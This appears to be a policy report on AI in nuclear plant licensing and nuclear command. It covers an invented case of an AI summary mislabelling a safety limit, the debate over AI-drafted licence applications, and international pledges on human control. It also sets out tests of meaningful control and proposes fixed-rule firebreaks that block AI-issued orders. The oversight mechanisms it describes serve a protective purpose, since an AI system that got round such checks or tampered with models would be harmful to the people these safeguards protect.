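A recent trial shows how an error could enter a licence application. In April 2026 the Energy Department announced that Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, had drafted a 208-page chapter of an application in about a day. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert reviewer found the result consistent with a first draft. But the department acknowledged that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits, which a plant must not exceed, from the operating ranges within which staff normally keep it.

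The trial used a generic reactor design, so this weakness put nobody at risk. At a working plant, a similar mistake could spread. As an invented example, suppose the cooling water normally stays between 290°C and 320°C, and the safety analysis sets a limit of 345°C.

1. An engineer asks an AI assistant to summarise the analysis, and the summary gives 345°C as the top of the normal range.
2. The engineer copies the figure into a new operating procedure.
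3. A reviewer follows the citation and finds 345°C in the original document. The number is genuine but its meaning is wrong, and the reviewer approves the procedure.
4. Months later, a minor fault lets the water warm to 335°C. The operators follow the procedure and do nothing.
5. A pump fails. The plant now has a margin of 10 degrees instead of at least 25, so it reaches the limit sooner.

If engineers based the protection system's settings on the original analysis, it should now shut the reactor down, and the wrong summary would have caused an unplanned shutdown. Radiation would be released only if other systems also failed, such as the shutdown system, the emergency cooling and the containment.

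Those failures become more likely if the same wrong summary has influenced several protections. Like warning sensors, layers of protection lose much of their value when they share an error. The three regulators mention the related danger that plants using the same AI system could all suffer the same fault. An assistant available to every American reactor could give many of them the same wrong summary, although its maker could correct the error everywhere once somebody noticed it.

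A plant can interrupt this path at the review with little extra work. A second engineer could take the limits from the original document before seeing the summary, then compare them with those in the summary.

The industry has not used AI long enough to show how often such mistakes happen. The regulators wrote in 2024 that it had limited experience with AI in safety and security applications. NIVA has been available to the whole fleet only since August 2026, so even a record without mistakes since then would be weak evidence of safety.

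### The dispute over AI-written licence applications

American regulators now have at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). Developers hope AI will help them write applications faster. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that this misunderstands the purpose of licensing, which is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. The documents record that understanding. Explaining why the cooling system would survive a fire forces an engineer to think through the fire, which editing an explanation written by AI may not do.

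Guerra and Khlaaf also expect language models to produce convincing text with subtle errors and omissions. They warn that reviewers may trust it too readily, and that checking it properly could take longer than writing the document without AI. For this last claim they cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. That is weak evidence about licensing in 2026, because the work is different and the tools have changed. Some of their accuracy figures are also dated. They cite a 2024 test in which models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. Gordian, by contrast, works from documents that engineers supply and cites them.

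Their better evidence is a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly write the arguments in a safety case. They also found no studies that compared the costs of different ways to produce these arguments or measured how automation affects the people who supervise it, so neither the promised savings nor the feared delays had firm support. Graydon and Lehman warned that automation changes the human's job in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

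Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that giving commercial models access to sensitive nuclear data could help other states or groups acquire weapons knowledge, and that attackers could tamper with the models. The Gordian trial used only openly available documents, and the next phase will need a secure system. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting.

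Supporters reply that experts remain responsible. Microsoft's Nelli Babayan said its licensing drafts were "created for human refinement", according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, Google and Others Seek to Flip the Nuclear AI Script*. The Energy Department wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. It attributes gaps in Gordian's chapter to incomplete source documents, and says the tool found inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. These replies address concerns about errors better than concerns about understanding, because an expert can correct a draft without having worked out its argument.

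The industry also says it has too few people. Lauderdale told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), that he saw no way to achieve the planned nuclear expansion without generative AI. A shortage of engineers is a good reason to automate searches and routine paperwork, but a poorer reason to automate safety arguments, because the same engineers would have to check them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) adds that AI could erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers, which would leave fewer people able to find its mistakes.

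Regulators may use the technology too. In slides, the NRC lists reviewing licence renewals and requests to raise a reactor's power as possible uses of generative AI. If an applicant and the regulator relied on similar models, both could overlook the same error, and the review would be less independent than it appeared.

Engineers could reduce this risk by writing the safety argument themselves and using AI only to search it for contradictions and missing evidence. They would still have to think the argument through, and if the software missed a contradiction, they would be no worse off unless they had relaxed their own checks. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory announced plans in 2025 for public tests of language models on nuclear work. To settle the dispute over drafting, researchers would also need to test the reviewers by planting errors in human and AI drafts and measuring how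 many the reviewers miss and how long the whole job takes.

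## Promises, laws and safeguards for human control

A power company needs a regulator's licence to run a reactor, and the regulator can order the reactor to be shut down. Nobody outside a government has similar authority over its nuclear weapons, so human control of them depends on the promises governments make to one another and the rules they set for themselves.

### What each promise covers

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. They repeated it in October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on behalf of all three. The promise applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, so, like General Cotton's pledge to the Senate, it covers some of the steps before a launch. But the three governments did not define "critical", and they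 promised only human "control and involvement", though an officer who approves every alert without reading it is still involved. The promise is political, so no court can enforce it.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower commitment in November 2024, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the declaration was not a formal agreement, and a later president has no legal duty to honour it. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, urged President Trump in May 2026 to reaffirm it.

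Two months before the Biden-Xi meeting, a summit in Seoul on military AI produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which also called for human control over nuclear use. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part, but China did not sign. China was therefore willing to promise Washington that humans would make the final decision on nuclear use, but not to sign the broader blueprint.

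The United States also has a domestic law on AI and nuclear weapons. Hays quotes section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, in which Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress mentioned how the weapons work, checks that messages really come from the command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. It did not mention early warning or planning. The section states a policy and does not prohibit any particular system. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

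### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not on that list, must have abstained.

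The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, not just the decision to launch, and includes any parts that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that could begin a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It also asks them to report voluntarily on what they have done, and puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution is a recommendation, because the Assembly cannot bind states on such matters.

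Britain, France and the United States opposed the text even though they had already promised something similar. France said on their behalf that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This complaint has some basis, because the Assembly discussed AI's opportunities mainly in connection with disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons, and did not mention software that might catch a false alarm. Still, the three governments could have voiced this objection and abstained, as many others did. They may also have disliked the request to publish how they would put human control into practice, though they did not say so.

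A companion resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States voting against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the U.S. delegation again objected to "centralized control" of the technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

Some supporters worried that rules for managing nuclear weapons safely might make the weapons seem legitimate. Zimbabwe's delegation said in its *Explanation of the vote after the vote* (2025) that its vote did not license any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. Many states without nuclear weapons want rules on AI to lead to disarmament, while those with nuclear weapons want rules that let them keep both the weapons and the software. This disagreement makes a binding agreement harder to reach. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint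 on AI in NC3* lists it among the resolution's main limits. RSIS thinks the resolution has at least created a place to continue the discussion.

### Two treaty conferences in 2026

Almost every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. Its members review it about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, calling this "disastrous for this regime".

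AI did not cause the conference's failure, which the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. Negotiators had already removed the passage on AI in nuclear command, so the conference would have adopted nothing on the subject even if it had succeeded. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the passage in earlier drafts.

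Members of a different treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, discussed AI in December. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that 75 countries called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states belongs to the treaty, and all of them boycotted the conference.

| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Legal force |
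|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | None |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | States that endorsed it, not including China | Actions concerning nuclear use | None |
| Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | US Congress | Actions to carry out a president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |
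| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 118 states in favour | The whole of nuclear command | Recommendation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Nobody | Nothing agreed | None |
| Prohibition treaty conference, December 2026 | 75 states | Nuclear weapons | An appeal to states outside the treaty |

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea took no part in either the 2022 statement or the Biden-Xi understanding.

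### The gap between approving and deciding

A government could keep the Biden-Xi promise even if software had shaped everything the president saw. If the software had combined a reflection and a faint echo into a false report of an attack, the president could approve a catastrophic mistake while remaining in full control of the order.

The 2022 promise requires more, but officials could meet its wording by placing a person at each step, even one who couldn't detect a mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on assessments written by AI or had to use AI to keep up. Daryl Kimball, in his Arms Control Association editorial, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He points out that governments haven't agreed on definitions or on any way to hold anyone accountable.

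Strategic Command already uses AI for work that neither section 1638 nor the Biden-Xi understanding covers. Its head said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, and named the analysis and interpretation of large streams of data as uses. Kimball quoted the statement in his July 2026 speech at Castel Gandolfo.

### Four questions for testing human control

A more useful standard would ask whether the person could stop a mistake. The earlier evidence on false alarms and automation bias suggests four questions:

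1. **Independent information.** Does the person have evidence that the software has not filtered or interpreted?
2. **Time.** Is there enough time after the output appears to check it?
3. **Authority to refuse.** Can the person say no without permission or punishment, and does the system stop if nobody answers?
4. **Ability to question.** Can the person find out what the output depends on, and whether it would change without one of the inputs?

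A system has to pass on all four, because strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. For example, an officer who has a direct radar feed but no time to look at it cannot check the system's answer, and neither can an officer who has plenty of time but no other evidence.

Two imagined systems both have a human in the loop. The first is a warning display that merges satellite and radar data into a single score. When the score passes 90 per cent, an officer has 60 seconds to confirm or reject the alert. Silence counts as confirmation, and the officer must write a justification afterwards only for a rejection. The second is a planning assistant that drafts responses to a possible regional crisis. Planners have three days to study its draft, while a separate team writes its own options from the original files.

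| Question | Warning display | Planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Fails: the officer sees only the score | Passes: the other team has not seen the draft |
| Time | Fails: calling the radar site takes two minutes | Passes: three days |
| Authority to refuse | Fails: silence approves the alert, and refusing is harder than agreeing | Passes: planners can delete, change or add any option |
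| Ability to question | Fails: the display does not show what each sensor reported | Passes: claims have links to sources, and planners can rerun the draft without any document |

Designers could fix much of the warning display by putting both direct feeds on the officer's desk, treating silence as "not confirmed" and requiring the same paperwork for either answer. They could not easily give the officer more time, and nobody can judge in 60 seconds whether a country is under attack. But they could instead ask whether the satellite and the radar have each reported the same objects, which an officer may be able to see in that time. Treating silence as "not confirmed" could delay a genuine warning if the officer had collapsed or lost contact. A government that can retaliate after an attack is better able to accept this delay.

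The planning assistant could fail the same test in a crisis. If the president wanted new options in ten minutes, the separate team would have no time to write its own list, and nobody would have time to follow the links. The software would be the same, but the staff would have lost their independent information and most of their ability to question it. Officials therefore need to apply the test to each use of a system, including emergency use, not just to the product they buy.

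They could check the answers by planting errors in exercises. If officers caught all of 300 planted errors, their commanders could be about 95 per cent confident that the officers would miss fewer than one in 100 under similar conditions. The exercises would need many correct outputs too, because an officer who rejected everything would also catch every error. Officers who expect planted errors will probably be more alert than usual, so the results would show the best they are likely to do in ordinary service.

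### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to conduct periodic fail-safe reviews that are independent of the people who run the weapons. The precedent is encouraging. After a review in the early 1990s led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, the US Navy fitted its missile submarines with locks that crews cannot open without a code sent from outside.

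Reviewers would first have to find where AI is used. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which can influence a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command. Reviewers who looked only at certified nuclear equipment would miss a chatbot that had helped write an intelligence report. They would need to trace a warning or a plan from the president back to its original sources, and apply the four questions wherever software had changed it.

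The reviews would cost little compared with new command systems, but reviewers who understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI would be hard to find. Periodic reviews also work better for equipment that stays the same for years than for models that change every few months. A government could solve this by requiring a new review whenever engineers retrained a model or connected it to a new data source.

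Rivals could perhaps read a review's terms of reference and the number of faults repaired, but they could not confirm that the review was thorough. The main benefit would not depend on their confidence, though, because a country that finds a fault in its own warning system makes both itself and its rivals safer, even if nobody else knows.

### Automated barriers to escalation

Kimball proposes that the major nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The talks would have to settle the design, but one possibility is a simple program with fixed rules, placed between an AI system and the rest of the command network. It could reject any message from the AI that would raise the alert level, change a missile's target or send an order to nuclear forces, unless an authorised person had started the action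 through a separate channel. The program would work like the controller that rejects unsafe settings for a reactor pump, and engineers could read and test every line of it.

A barrier can block an action, but it can't prevent false information from misleading people. In the case of the Chinese ship in spring 2026, it would have blocked an AI agent that tried to order an interception, but not the false report that persuaded officers to plan one. It would also have difficulty preventing conventional strikes on sites that turn out to have a nuclear role, because planners could program it to protect only the nuclear sites they knew about.

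The main danger is that a barrier would block a valid order, or that an enemy would learn how to trigger it. Commanders would probably insist on an override, which would itself need protection from mistakes and intruders. Governments could exchange designs and test results at little risk, but a rival could not confirm that the barrier was running inside a secret command centre. As with fail-safe reviews, each country could still benefit from building a barrier even if others did not.

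### A renewed promise between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The official talks stalled after the Biden-Xi understanding that November. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but according to CNAS they did not discuss AI in depth and no further talks followed. In May 2026 they agreed in Beijing to launch a new government dialogue, as recorded in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Unofficial talks have been steadier. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought together experts from both countries since October 2019, and members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson).

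In a separate article, Tsinghua CISS says the 2024 understanding drew "a clear red line", while Brookings stresses that it fell short of a formal agreement. Both descriptions are fair. The understanding draws a clear line against machines deciding to launch, but it doesn't cover machines that report an attack.

Brookings recommends an ongoing exchange instead of a negotiation. Each side would explain how it identifies and reduces particular risks, and might promise to contact the other quickly about urgent events. CNAS wants specialists to discuss AI in nuclear operations at the working level. These talks could address questions that presidents are unlikely to settle at a summit, such as whether a person must see separate sensor data before confirming an attack.

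A renewed promise would require almost nothing of either side, so it would be easy to obtain but weak evidence of good intentions. Neither side could verify that the other was keeping it. It might still be useful inside each government, because an officer or legislator who objected to a new system could cite it. Talks could also make a false alarm less frightening by giving each side a rough idea of how the other checks its warnings. But they would leave out Russia, whose arsenal is much larger than China's.

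### Limits for each function

Governments could also decide separately what AI may do in each part of nuclear command. This would be less sweeping than the Lords committee's proposed ban and more specific than the Rome Declaration's treaty against "reckless integration". One possible set of limits, based on whether people could catch an error in time, would be:

| Function | AI could | AI could not |
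|---|---|---|
| Warning | Flag doubtful tracks and faulty sensors | Delete a track or replace the direct feeds |
| Planning | Draft options and look for gaps when staff have days to check | Rank strike options for a president during an attack |
| Conferencing | Help diagnose a broken connection | Summarise the warning as the only account leaders receive |
| Orders | Look for intruders on the network | Create, approve or alter an order |
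| Managing forces | Predict breakdowns and schedule repairs | Change alert levels or targets |

The military would lose some speed, especially in planning during a crisis and in routing messages. It would also have to enforce the boundary with systems bought for missile defence. A rule covering any software whose output reaches a nuclear decision would be harder to evade than one covering equipment labelled "nuclear".

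### Why software is hard to verify

Limits on AI software are harder to verify than limits on missiles or submarines. Inspectors can count missile silos and satellites can photograph submarines in port, but neither can see software, and engineers can replace it overnight. The two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, have also lost the legal basis for inspecting each other's arsenals, since New START, the last treaty limiting them, expired in early 2026.

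Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A government could publish a hash of its program, a short number calculated from all the code that changes if anyone alters the code. If it later showed the program to inspectors, they could recalculate the hash and confirm that this was the version it had committed to. They would still need to establish that the computers in the command centre were running that version, and that no other program was changing the data first. A nuclear power is also unlikely to allow such an inspection, because the inspectors might discover weaknesses that their own government could exploit.

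Verification is less important for a promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons than for a promise to avoid faster AI for warning or planning. A leader who lets software launch the weapons gives up personal power and risks an accidental war, so most leaders have selfish reasons not to do it. Some might be tempted to coerce an enemy with the threat of an automatic launch, but they would want the enemy to know about it. With faster AI for warning or planning, each side might suspect the other of cheating in secret to gain an advantage, and a commander could use that suspicion to justify cheating too. Governments are therefore more likely to keep limits that make their own forces safer, such as direct sensor feeds and barriers against unauthorised orders, than limits that leave them at a disadvantage if a rival cheats.

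### The risks of refusing all AI

A complete ban on AI would keep out software that could make nuclear forces safer, though it would be simple to explain and would avoid arguments about which uses are reckless. Existing equipment fails too, and attackers will not give up AI because defenders have. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic with evidence that governments and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations. A country that refused to use AI to look for intruders might leave its command network more exposed.

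Herbert Lin, who has also warned with Paul Slovic about AI's effect on leaders in a crisis, proposed in 2025 comparing the costs and benefits of AI in nuclear systems. The result depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that old equipment causes two serious false alarms per decade, and an AI monitor would prevent one of them. If the only alternative were doing nothing, the monitor would be worth having as long as it caused fewer than one new false alarm per decade and hid no real attacks. But fixed-rule error checks might prevent an average of 0.8 false alarms per decade without AI. The monitor would then prevent only 0.2 more per decade, so to be worth adding it would have to cause fewer than one false alarm in 50 years. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from live operation alone, engineers would need about 150 years without a false alarm caused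 by the AI.

Weighing benefits against risks can justify adopting AI for some uses and strictly banning it for others. The case for AI is stronger where designers can limit the harm it does. A monitor that can only flag a faulty circuit can do only modest harm, even if nobody fully understands the model. A model that combines data from all the sensors into one verdict could cause a false alarm or hide an attack, so its small benefit over simpler software would have to outweigh a large and poorly measured risk.

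Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they saw modest progress on human control and called China's 2024 promise a valuable first step. They judged that nuclear AI was a low priority for the Pentagon, although work continued on using AI to protect nuclear command from cyber attack. Kimball, by contrast, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command. The two accounts may differ partly because they make different comparisons. AI can be spreading through Strategic Command's data analysis while conventional forces adopt it much faster.

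If Scharre and Depp are right, governments still have time to write limits for each function before they buy systems that will last for decades. That weakens both the case for an emergency blanket ban and the commanders' case for hurrying.

A national calculation of costs and benefits can also leave out harm to people in other countries. If a false alarm in one country leads to a launch, most of the victims may live elsewhere, and a government that counts only its own security will accept more of that risk than those victims would. The 118 governments that voted for the UN resolution can reasonably expect to be told how human control works in practice, even though none of them could inspect the software.
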